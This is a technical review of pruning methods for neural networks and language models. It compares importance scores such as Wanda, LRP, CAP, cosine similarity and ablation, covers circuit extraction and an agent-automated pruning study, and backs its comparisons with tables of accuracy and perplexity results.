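Molchanov and colleagues found that removing parts of ResNet-18 in an order fixed at the start did clearly worse than updating the scores after each step, for both the gradient score and the oracle. Even an exact ranking of the effects of removing each part alone went out of date as pruning continued. In the larger ResNet-101, removing 10,000 neurons in one step and then fine-tuning gave an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed neurons in batches of 100.

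Recomputing the scores gave little benefit in another kind of model. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) examined networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms. First-order estimates of the joint change became less accurate as pruning increased but stayed strongly correlated with the actual change. Recomputing the scores after every 6.25 percentage points of pruning made the estimates more accurate at high pruning ratios, but the actual changes were about as large as with one-step pruning.

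Joint effects also explain why pruning methods often discard the sign of a score. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed feature maps in the order given by the oracle, without updating it or retraining the network. Accuracy stayed higher when they started with the maps that had the smallest absolute effect on the loss than when they started with those whose removal lowered it most. The signed ranking did worse even though it was more faithful to each single ablation. Removing a part with a large effect in either direction changes the signals that later parts receive, and these changes accumulate.

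### Why no test can cover every combination

Testing every possible selection is impractical for larger parts, just as it is for single weights. VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, which gives 2⁴²²⁴ possible subsets. In the example model, there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ ways to remove 34 (about 10%) of the 336 heads.

Molchanov and colleagues could run the full search only on one layer of a very small network. The layer's 16 neurons have 65,536 subsets. They compared the best subset of each size with the result of a greedy search, which repeatedly measures the remaining neurons and removes the one whose removal does the least harm. When they removed only a few neurons, the full search was not significantly better than the greedy one. This supports greedy removal in small steps within one layer, but the experiment could not test interactions between layers.

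Researchers often validate a score instead by removing parts in order of the score and plotting performance against sparsity, which gives a pruning curve. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) used this test in *ExPLAIND* for scores that trace each weight's influence throughout training. They kept the highest-scoring weights of a small image classifier at sparsities from 70% to 99%. The pruned network's accuracy was comparable to that of a network pruned with a magnitude-based method that retrained after each step, and its outputs stayed closer to the original network's.

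A pruning curve tests only one ordering. Each point removes everything the previous point removed and more, so the selections it tests are closely related. Shuffling the scores within the kept half of the weights would not change the result at 50% sparsity. A good curve is evidence that the kept weights are enough for the task, but it doesn't show that each score matches the weight's effect or that another selection would do worse. The same limit applies to layer heuristics such as cosine similarity if the only test is the pruned model's performance.

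This may be acceptable for a compression project, since the engineer needs one good selection and can test it directly. A poor result on the curve is less informative, because inaccurate scores, unrepeatable effects or interactions could each cause it.

Fine-tuning after pruning further complicates the test. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared training loss immediately after pruning with accuracy on test images after fine-tuning. In three image networks, the Kendall rank correlation between them was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Even a perfect measurement of the joint effect would hardly have predicted which selection would perform best after fine-tuning. These networks were small enough to retrain, while language models often receive only brief fine-tuning or none, so damage immediately after pruning may matter more for them. An engineer who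 plans to fine-tune the pruned model should compare selections after fine-tuning.

### A practical check

An engineer can still test the selection that the compressed model will use, and the compute this takes does not depend on the number of possible selections. The compute figures below are for the example model and its 128 calibration examples.

1. Choose the substitute that the finished model will contain, either zero or a stored constant, and use it in every ablation.
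2. Ablate a stratified sample, one that covers the whole range of scores. For heads, simply ablate all 336. For neurons, sort them by score, divide them into ten bands and draw 20 groups of 100 neurons from each band. Ablating these 200 groups takes 25,600 forward passes. The average harm should rise from the lowest band to the highest.
3. Record the results for each half of the examples separately, which needs no extra passes, and check that the two halves rank the groups similarly before judging the score.
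4. Ablate the entire planned set at once. This takes only 128 passes, plus another 128 for the intact model. Compare the rise in loss with the sum of the separate effects and with the rise from 20 random sets that remove the same number of parts from each layer.
5. If the planned set does much more damage than the sum, restore its parts one at a time while the others stay ablated. For 34 heads, this takes 4,352 passes. Keep the head whose return lowers the loss most, replace it in the plan with another candidate, and test the new set. If no single head helps, restore pairs or small groups, since several missing parts may depend on one another.
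6. Remove the parts in batches and recompute the scores after each batch. Repeat the joint test on held-out examples, measuring accuracy as well as loss.

Suppose the separate effects of the 34 heads add up to 0.10, but removing the heads together raises the loss by 0.60. If removing the random sets raises it by 0.90 on average, the scores are still useful, but their sum badly understates the damage. If the random sets also average 0.60, the ranking is no better than chance within layers, however well it matched the single ablations.

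## Pruning weights and attention heads with the scores

An engineer pruning a model with importance scores has to choose the unit to remove (such as a weight or an attention head), which units to rank against one another, and whether to remove them all at once or in stages. These choices can determine which of two scoring methods produces the better pruned model.

### From scores to a mask

Pruning can remove single weights, MLP neurons or attention heads. Removing a neuron deletes all its input and output weights. In the 1.5-billion-weight example model, this is three sets of 1,536 weights, or 4,608 per neuron. Heads are harder to remove cleanly because in many current models several heads share one set of key and value matrices. The 12 heads in each block of the example model share two sets. Deleting a head removes only its own query and output weights, since other heads still use the shared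 matrices.

A pruning method can rank weights within each row, across a layer or across the whole model. Suppose a layer's weights score 8 and 6 in one row and 3 and 1 in the other, and half of them must be deleted. Ranking within rows deletes the 6 and the 1, while ranking across the layer deletes the 3 and the 1, which leaves the second row's output with no inputs. If a second layer's weights score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ranking all eight weights together deletes that entire layer and nothing from the first.

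Whether it is a mistake to prune a layer heavily because its scores are small depends on what the scores measure. If they estimate the rise in loss, small scores mean that the layer matters little. If they depend on the size of the activations, as Wanda's do, small scores may only reflect a difference in scale. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct grow about tenfold with depth. Ranking all the model's neurons together by activation-based scores and removing the lowest-scoring 30% takes out 98% of the neurons in the first four layers.

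One-shot pruning computes every score on the intact model and deletes everything below a threshold. Repeated pruning removes a batch of weights or heads, recomputes the scores and continues. Recomputing the scores can catch some joint effects but multiplies the compute. The comparisons with Wanda below all use one-shot pruning.

### LRP against Wanda and magnitude

Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP, which traces a model's output back to its weights, with Wanda and weight magnitude on three models from the Llama family. They zeroed half the weights in every row of every linear layer and did no fine-tuning. For LRP and Wanda, they averaged the results over three calibration sets of 128 C4 sequences each. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

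| Model | Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Accuracy | 48.74% | 41.38% | 45.46% | 44.71% |
| TinyLlama | Perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 59.67% | 51.26% | 55.92% | 54.72% |
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 63.91% | 38.77% | 57.07% | 55.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

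Magnitude pruning reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 38.77%, barely above the 36% or so expected from guessing on these questions. Wanda had the highest accuracy of the three methods on every model. It beat LRP by 1.89 points on Llama-3-8B, and the standard errors across calibration sets were only 0.11 and 0.20. About a third of that lead came from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which Wanda scored 78.13% and LRP 73.87%. The two methods had almost the same perplexity on this model. LRP also needs far more memory, about 60 gigabytes for one TinyLlama sequence compared with 5 for Wanda.

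LRP did better when the aim was to isolate the circuit for a narrow task. Hatefi and colleagues tested this on the two-names task with OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights. They computed scores on sets of 128 sentences, then removed more and more MLP weights and plotted accuracy against sparsity. LRP found sparser circuits than Wanda, and both did much better than plain gradients. LRP also did best at removing whole MLP neurons, but no method worked well for removing attention heads.

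### Why the order reverses

The two experiments used different tasks and also ranked the scores differently. For Llama, Hatefi and colleagues ranked both scores within rows. For OPT-125M, they used the grouping that worked best for each score, which was within rows for Wanda and across all layers for LRP.

Ranking weights within each row removes most of what LRP adds to Wanda. On a single token, LRP scores the weight from input i to unit j as w_ij·a_i·R_j/z_j, where a_i is the input's value, z_j is the unit's total input and R_j is the unit's relevance. R_j/z_j is the same for every weight in the row that feeds unit j, so the absolute score ranks those weights by |w_ij·a_i|, as Wanda does on one token. LRP's information about how much unit j matters can help only when weights from different rows are ranked together.

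With many tokens, the two rankings can differ because Wanda adds squares, while LRP adds signed numbers that may cancel. Suppose a weight's input equals 1 on two tokens, and R_j/z_j is 1 on one and −1 on the other. The LRP scores sum to 0, but the Wanda score is √2 times the weight's absolute value. Such cancellation makes LRP's estimate noisier when there are few examples.

The results with more calibration data fit this explanation. With 8,192 examples, LRP lowered TinyLlama's perplexity to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128 examples, but computing those LRP scores takes more than 11 hours. The distribution of Wanda's scores hardly changed even when Hatefi and colleagues used a single example. The two-names sentences are far more alike than web pages are, so 128 of them probably give LRP a steadier estimate.

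The sparsity level also matters, because LRP gives high scores to a small share of the weights, while Wanda spreads its scores more evenly. Finding a very sparse circuit only requires the top of the ranking to be right. At 50% sparsity, the cutoff falls among weights whose LRP scores are low and close together, so noise can easily change their order. LRP also worked well for removing unwanted behaviour, which depends on the top of the ranking too. Removing 100 MLP neurons from OPT-125M, about 0.3% of the total, made its responses to provocative prompts less toxic without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text.

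Hatefi and colleagues leave other ways of grouping the weights in Llama models to future work, so their results don't show which of these differences matters most. The most useful test still to be run is LRP with whole-model ranking on Llama-3-8B.

A score can also depend less on the task than its formula suggests. In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) scored neurons in T5, an older language model, by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the correct label's probability. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from each layer, without retraining. In most cases this worked better than removing the neurons with the smallest activations, which did about as well as removing neurons at random. But scores computed from random wrong labels sometimes worked about as well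 as scores from the correct ones, so part of the benefit must have come from finding neurons that the output is sensitive to in general.

### Causal Attribution Pruning

Sheth and colleagues start from head ablations and use the results to score individual weights, a method they call Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP). They zero each head's output in turn and measure Δ(h), the rise in loss on reasoning problems. The problems come from GSM8K, from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, and from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They split the problems into subsets and take the median effect, so that a few extreme examples cannot dominate. A factor for each head then follows from

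I(h) = 1 + 9·(Δ(h) − Δ_min)/(Δ_max − Δ_min),

and the score of a weight belonging to head h is

S_ij = |W_ij|·I(h).

The factor runs from 1 for the least important head to 10 for the most important. CAP deletes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model. A weight of 0.01 in the most important head scores 0.1, so CAP would delete a weight of 0.09 in the least important head first. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so scoring them on 128 problems from each set takes 393,216 forward passes, compared with 384 for Wanda.

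Sheth and colleagues tested CAP against Wanda on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Model | Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | Unpruned | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.44 |
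| Llama-3-8B | 20% | Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | Unpruned | 42.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% | 6.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | Wanda | 46.4% | 65.1% | 34.0% | 5.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | CAP | 45.7% | 65.3% | 34.2% | 5.85 |
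| Mistral-7B | 20% | Wanda | 43.6% | 63.8% | 34.9% | 5.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | CAP | 44.4% | 64.8% | 33.4% | 5.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | Wanda | 11.5% | 49.5% | 44.7% | 9.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | CAP | 27.3% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 10.5 |

At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP was ahead in 9 of the 12 accuracy comparisons. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3 at 20%, where CAP scored 70.8% and Wanda 43.9%. On GSM8K at the same sparsity, CAP was 6.7 points behind. On Mistral, no difference exceeded 1.5 points until sparsity reached 50%, where CAP scored higher on all three tasks.

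The figures are noisy, so even large differences are hard to trust. The GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3 pruned with Wanda rose from 59.5% to 72.1% as sparsity increased from 10% to 20%. If the scores are fixed, the 20% mask removes all the weights that the 10% mask removes, plus an equal number of others, so the extra pruning is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic. On ARC-Challenge, both pruned versions of Mistral did better at 50% sparsity than at 20%.

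The answer format may explain some of these jumps. The tests score only a final line in a prescribed form, so a small change in how a model ends its answers can change accuracy by many points. Guessing yes or no on StrategyQA would give about 50% accuracy, so CAP's 6.9% at 50% sparsity suggests that the pruned Llama-3 rarely produced an answer in that form.

The Wanda baseline also looks weak. At 50% sparsity it raised Llama-3's perplexity to 55.6, while Hatefi and colleagues measured 9.86 with Wanda at the same sparsity. They pruned the base model and calibrated on web text, but the two unpruned models had nearly the same perplexity (6.13 and 6.23). A gap of more than fivefold after pruning is surprising, and a better-tuned Wanda might have removed much of CAP's advantage.

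### Why averaged head scores fail for MLP weights

CAP ablates only heads, so it has no measurements for the MLP weights, which make up about four-fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's blocks. It gives every MLP weight the average factor of the heads in the same block. This assumes that a block's MLP matters when its heads do, but a block can have dispensable heads and an essential MLP. Because the MLP weights in a block share one factor, CAP chooses among them by magnitude alone.

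Averaging also weakens the protection. If one of a block's 32 heads has a factor of 10 and the others have 1, the MLP's factor is 41/32, or about 1.3. A weight of 0.02 then scores 0.2 in the important head but only 0.026 in the MLP. As the engineer raises the threshold to increase sparsity, pruning deletes mostly MLP weights, including some that the model needs.

Sheth and colleagues blame this for the collapse of Llama-3 at 50% sparsity. But CAP also ranks the weights within each head by magnitude, which could be enough to cause the collapse. In the experiment by Hatefi and colleagues, magnitude pruning alone raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity to 206.82 but Llama-2-7B's only to 16.13. The damage from magnitude pruning thus varies greatly between models, which might also explain why Mistral did not collapse under CAP. Sheth and colleagues did not test plain magnitude pruning, so we can't tell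 how much the head scores helped. A cleaner test would multiply Wanda's score by the head factor and compare the result with plain Wanda.

They preferred this scheme to removing whole heads because, in development runs, accuracy fell sharply when the program removed a few important heads by mistake. In exploratory runs, CAP did worse than Wanda on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. They suggest that a head's importance in such a model depends on which MLPs a token passes through, so a single average score describes it poorly. They give no figures for either finding.

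### Running a circuit as a small model

Most circuit-finding methods don't let an engineer keep only a task's circuit and run it as a small model, because the parts outside the circuit still supply outputs, computed on other prompts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* describes a method that does, and tests it on GPT-2 small.

The program starts at the last block and works backwards. It replaces one head's output with the head's average over task prompts and measures the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold α, the program deletes the head and stores the average as a constant. It then tests the next head with all the earlier deletions in place, so each test includes their joint effect. It can test whole MLP blocks in the same way. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12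 MLP blocks, so the search needs only 156 tests. The threshold limits the increase in divergence from each deletion but not the total increase, so the finished model still needs a separate test.

The tasks were predicting the third letter of an acronym, choosing the correct one of two names, and completing a range of years with a later year.

| Task | Parts the program could remove | Accuracy | Reduction in weights |
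|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | Heads | 99.9% | 32.9% |
| Acronym | Heads and MLP blocks | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| Two names | Heads | 100.0% | 28.7% |
| Two names | Heads and MLP blocks | 96.5% | 72.3% |
| Later year | Heads | 100.0% | 32.7% |
| Later year | Heads and MLP blocks | 99.8% | 82.8% |

Attention heads hold only a third of the weights in GPT-2 small's blocks, so the 32.9% reduction on the acronym task meant removing all but two of the 144 heads. These percentages exclude the embedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. When they are included, the largest reduction is a little over 56% of the whole model.

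These reductions were possible because the program replaced outputs with stored averages. When it replaced them with zero on the acronym task, it could remove only about 20% of the weights before accuracy fell sharply. But the averages come from prompts that all follow one template, so they can include information those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a capital letter comes next. The small model would probably do worse on the same task if the prompts were worded differently. The paper tests only single-token answers to prompts of fixed length.

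The extracted models kept only 20 to 57% of the heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand for these tasks, and at most 6% of the other heads. Some of the hand-identified heads contribute little, and others can be replaced with a constant. Compressing a model for a task therefore doesn't require keeping the whole mechanism that an interpretability researcher would want to explain.

### Using pruning to find circuits

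Pruning alone would be a convenient way to find a circuit, because pruning scores take much less compute than a circuit search. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works using FLAP, which scores heads from their weights and activations. They compared its results with circuits found by path patching, a form of activation patching that traces effects along the connections between parts of the model.

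They also built a version called Contrastive-FLAP, with the score

S_ij = |W_ij|·‖X − X′‖,

where X holds the inputs to the weight on the original prompts and X′ holds those on counterfactual prompts. This is Wanda's formula with the difference between two inputs in place of the input itself. A head that behaves the same way on both prompts scores close to zero.

In GPT-2 small, path patching found 5 heads that together retained 74.7% of the model's preference for the right pronoun after a gendered name. The pruning methods FLAP and Contrastive-FLAP had to keep 87 and 38 heads, respectively, to perform about as well. Across five tasks, the path-patching circuits were at least 48% smaller than FLAP's and at least 4% smaller than Contrastive-FLAP's when performance was matched. Andersen and colleagues conclude that pruning alone does not recover minimal circuits, partly because it scores each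 head without considering how heads work together.

Their performance test runs every head outside the circuit on the counterfactual prompt, so it doesn't detect heads that do the same necessary job on both prompts. A circuit that is minimal by this test can therefore be too small to work as a compressed model.

Keeping heads from both rankings can preserve more of the model's behavior than using either ranking alone. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the 195 heads that FLAP kept retained 2.0% of the original preference, and the 250 that Contrastive-FLAP kept retained 21.3%. The two sets overlap only partly, and together their 317 heads retained 70.9%.

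In Accelerated Path Patching, Andersen and colleagues use this combined set as a filter and run path patching only on the heads inside it. Across four models and five tasks, the filter removed 56 to 74% of the heads from the search, and the whole procedure needed 2.5 to 15 times less arithmetic. The final circuits retained 70.4% of the original preference on average, compared with 76.0% for path patching on the full model. Like the lenient attribution threshold that Gu and colleagues used before mask training, the filter saves compute but can discard heads that belong in the circuit.

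### Skills that are not localized

Pruning can separate a skill from the rest of a model only if the skill depends on some parts much more than on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a smaller model specialized in Python code. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying each of its weights by that weight's gradient, adding the products, and taking the absolute value of the sum. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons.

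The loss on Python rose quickly even at low sparsity. A little further training on Python, called healing, recovered most of the lost performance. After moderate healing, pruning random neurons worked about as well as pruning the lowest-scoring ones.

Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no clear division into Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that they can find with their score. The score may be partly responsible, since it correlated only moderately with true ablation effects. Writing Python is also a broad skill that uses much of the knowledge stored in a language model. Christ and colleagues found a cleaner separation for grade-school maths, but they removed individual weights, which is more selective than removing whole neurons.

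In a toy experiment on how skills overlap, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to report whether certain input bits contained an odd number of ones. Each network learned two compound tasks that used separate bits. The researchers then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable with brief training. The other task often remained partly recoverable too, so the surviving neurons served both. The amount of overlap varied with the random seed.

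Training the network first on the wanted task, with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights, removed the overlap. The penalty pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. After pruning, the unwanted task could not be recovered at any sparsity. The same penalty made Llama-3.2-1B easier to prune, but pruning it directly and then healing it was more efficient overall.

For a given final size and amount of training data, pruning and healing Llama-3.2-1B still gave a lower loss on Python than training a small model from scratch, whether on the code alone or on the outputs of a larger model. Most of this benefit seems to come from starting with trained weights, and little from the choice of neurons.

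Training a model with most of its weights held at zero can make its skills easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has only 9 connections. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, so the method is not a practical form of compression.

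### Pruning run by an AI agent

Koltcov and colleagues automated the whole procedure with an AI agent running on the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent could inspect the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and write its own analysis code. Its goal was to remove as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering the model's BLEU score by more than 0.01 on any of three kinds of differential equation. BLEU measures how closely the wording or notation of an answer matches a reference, so a correct solution in unusual notation can score badly. In each of three runs, the agent used 6 to 8 of the 50 evaluations it was allowed on a development set.

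Koltcov and colleagues then tested the final masks on two sets of problems that the agent had not seen. They also checked whether the solutions were mathematically correct, although the agent had not been asked to preserve correctness. The table shows the correctness results for second-order equations.

| Mask | Neurons removed | Where most removals fell | Correct, first hidden set | Correct, second hidden set |
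|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 81% | 84% |
| Run 1 | 22% | Spread over all depths | 68% | 81% |
| Run 2 | 15% | Last seven layers | 76% | 79% |
| Run 3 | 12.5% | First six layers | 79% | 90% |

The masks from runs 2 and 3 stayed within the BLEU limit on both hidden sets. The 22% mask slightly exceeded the limit on the first set, where BLEU dropped by 0.013 on two kinds of equation.

The masks from runs 2 and 3 have only 86 neurons in common. If the agent had chosen both at random, they would share about 4,700. The model can therefore lose either of two almost entirely different sets of neurons and still solve most of the problems. No single list of unimportant neurons could describe this. The model may not be able to lose both sets at once, since the neurons in one may compensate when the other is removed.

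Random selection, Wanda and a gradient-based score all broke the BLEU limit, even when they removed only 5% of the neurons from each layer. The agent mostly used Wanda or a similar activation-based measure itself, so this does not show that it had found a better score. It also chose the calibration text and how many neurons to remove from each layer, while the baselines used fixed settings. The choice of text alone seems to have mattered a great deal. In one run, the agent used Wanda to remove 20% of the neurons from each layer, calibrating on the model's complete answers. Its mask largely matched the baseline's 20% mask, but the pruned model solved 70% of the second-order equations on the development set, compared with 44% for the baseline.

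Koltcov and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a second task, sorting short comments into seven emotions. They wrote an ordinary search program that tried different pruning settings under the same limit of 50 evaluations. It removed 15.9% of the neurons using Wanda with whole-model ranking, and the pruned model passed on both hidden sets. The agent's three runs removed 14%, 21.4% and 55%, and the 55% mask failed on the second hidden set. The simple search did about as well as the agent's successful runs.

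The unpruned model was barely better than chance at this task, so the limit on lost performance was easy to meet. The limit also applied only to which of the seven labels the model gave the highest probability. Before pruning, 39% of the model's own answers on the first hidden set named one of the seven emotions. After the agent's 21.4% mask was applied, 2% did, although the mask had passed the test.

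## Removing whole layers and dividing the budget between them

Llama-3-8B has only 32 blocks, so an engineer who wants to remove whole layers can ablate each one and measure the damage directly. This takes little enough compute to be a practical alternative to the quick scores usually used instead.

### Cosine similarity

The most common quick score compares the vector that enters a block with the vector that leaves it. A block adds its output to the residual stream. If it adds almost nothing, the two vectors nearly coincide, and later blocks would receive almost the same input without it. For an input x and an output y, the score is

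s = average over tokens of 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖·‖y‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For example, if x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Scoring every block takes one forward pass per calibration example. The engineer then removes the blocks with the lowest scores.

The score measures how far a block turns the vector, but not how much later blocks depend on that change. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a block can have an arbitrarily low score and still be essential. For any labelled calibration set, the paper constructs a transformer that answers every example correctly but gets every one wrong once its lowest-scoring block is removed.

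The simplest version of the proof uses three blocks and vectors of three numbers. The correct answer is class 0, which the model outputs if the first number is larger than the second. The vector starts as (0, 1, 0).

1. Block 1 adds 100 to the third number, giving (0, 1, 100).
2. Block 2 adds 1 to the first number, giving (1, 1, 100).
3. Block 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third, giving (101, 1, 0).

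Blocks 1 and 3 each score about 0.99, and block 2 scores 0.00005. But without block 2, block 3 has nothing to amplify, so the vector ends as (0, 1, 0) and the model chooses the wrong class. The example also depends on the third number, which never affects the answer but changes enough to give blocks 1 and 3 their high scores.

The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. To test trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single blocks from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They did not test the first two or last two blocks, which are clearly important. Removing blocks with higher cosine scores tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Cosine similarity gave a block its exact rank in 6.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random guessing among 28 ranks. Block 16 of OLMo had a low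 cosine score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

Cosine scores also barely changed between datasets, although the measured damage varied greatly. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, but by about 1% on the programming set CodeAlpaca. Cosine scores therefore give an engineer little help in choosing which blocks to keep to protect a particular skill, such as maths.

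### Ablation as a pruning rule

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring each block by the accuracy lost without it:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the block − r)/(full accuracy − r),

where r is the accuracy of guessing and neither difference may fall below zero. If guessing gives 25%, the full model 65% and the ablated model 45%, the block scores 0.5. A negative score means that removing the block improves accuracy.

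They used this score to remove 25% of Llama-3-8B and compared the results with those of other rules on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They recomputed every rule's scores after each removal. The table gives mean accuracy without fine-tuning for three kinds of calibration data. The unpruned model scored 69.99%, and guessing would give about 34%.

| Score | Training data of the tested task | Mixture from all eight tasks | C4 web text |
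|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under ablation | 67.49% | 65.04% | 50.23% |
| Cosine similarity | 59.54% | 60.10% | 59.69% |
| Perplexity added under ablation | 54.88% | 47.06% | 52.69% |
| Taylor (gradient times weight) | 52.39% | 56.06% | 56.19% |

When the task was known in advance, ablation scored by accuracy lost only 2.5 points, compared with more than 10 for cosine similarity. With web text from C4, it did worst of the four methods. Accuracy on C4 counted only whether the model correctly predicted the last token of each example, which is a coarse measure. The ranking by perplexity also did poorly on C4, so coarseness is probably not the whole explanation. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between web text and the test questions.

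The perplexity row shows that ablation alone is not enough. Both ablation scores come from removing each block, but the perplexity-based score did worse than cosine similarity with all three calibration sets. The successful ablation score used the same measure as the test, on the same kind of questions. This supports the earlier conclusion that the scoring target can matter as much as the scoring method.

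The low Taylor result is weaker evidence against gradient-based scores in general. This version adds up absolute values for individual weights, so opposite effects within a block cannot cancel. Gradients are also poor at predicting the effect of a change as large as removing a whole block.

An earlier experiment by Gromov and colleagues suggested that reasoning tasks need nearly every layer, because performance on them fell quickly when layers were removed by cosine similarity. Better scores might show that these tasks need fewer. With the ablation score, Llama-3-8B kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after losing 22% of its layers. Part of this difference comes from the removal procedure, since Gromov and colleagues removed adjacent layers together.

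### Greedy removal

The ablation method is the greedy search that Molchanov and colleagues used on neurons, applied to blocks. It deletes the block whose removal lowers accuracy least, then retests all the remaining blocks before the next deletion.

Greedy removal of 8 of 32 blocks takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 tests, because the remaining blocks are tested again after each deletion. A one-shot ranking takes 32 tests, and testing every possible set of eight would take about 10.5 million. The greedy method can still miss the best set because it never restores a deleted block.

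Most of the advantage comes from recomputing the scores. When Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the blocks only once, mean accuracy across the eight tasks was 60.6% with ablation and 59.9% with cosine similarity. Greedy removal, which recomputes the scores, raised the ablation mean by nearly 7 points. More than half of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 84.0%. Ranking the blocks once did better on three of the eight tasks, by 0.4 to 3 points.

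Their experiments on Mistral show why an initial ranking goes out of date as blocks are removed. On MathInstruct, removing block 23 or any one of several other blocks improved accuracy. Once block 23 was gone, some of the others became neutral or useful, so the separate gains could not simply be added together. Block 17 began with moderate importance and became essential as later blocks were removed. Removing eight blocks at once by their initial scores left an accuracy of 22%, compared with 44% for greedy removal. Cosine scores change less because deleting a block can affect only the inputs of later blocks.

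On one NVIDIA L40S GPU, removing 25% of Llama-3-8B took an average of 4.6 hours with ablation and 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity. The gradient-based Taylor score was the slowest here, at 10.4 hours. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-weight model would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two H100s, depending on the length of the calibration examples. The scores began to settle after about 500 examples, which limits how much data an engineer needs.

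### What healing changes

Fine-tuning after pruning can make up for a poor choice of blocks. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned model on its task's training data for up to ten epochs (complete passes through the data). The table gives mean performance on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The random column averages five random choices of blocks.

| Blocks removed | Ablation | Cosine similarity | Random |
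|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

At 25% removal, healing nearly eliminated the difference between ablation and cosine similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues also describe random removal as competitive here, but in their per-task results it was about 15 points behind on this scale. It came close on some tasks but was far behind on MMLU, at 34.6% accuracy compared with 61.6% for ablation. At 50%, the gap between ablation and cosine similarity reopened. Nearly half of it came from MMLU, where the model pruned by cosine similarity scored barely above chance even after healing.

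These figures do not measure how much performance the model lost through compression, because the unpruned model was not fine-tuned on the tasks. It would score 54.7 on the same scale, less than either healed model at 25%. Hinostroza and colleagues also used the test questions to choose the best epoch for each model, so every healed score is somewhat optimistic.

For removing a quarter of the blocks and then fine-tuning on a known task, cosine similarity gives almost the same result as ablation in a small fraction of the time. Ablation is worth the extra time when removing more blocks or when the model won't be fine-tuned afterward.

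### Giving layers different sparsities

An engineer can also prune blocks by different amounts instead of deleting some and leaving the rest whole. Wanda and SparseGPT normally apply the same sparsity to every layer. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pruned layers one at a time to test how much their sensitivity differs. Using Wanda to remove 70% of the weights in a single layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity by 0.04 for the least sensitive layer and 0.55 for the most sensitive.

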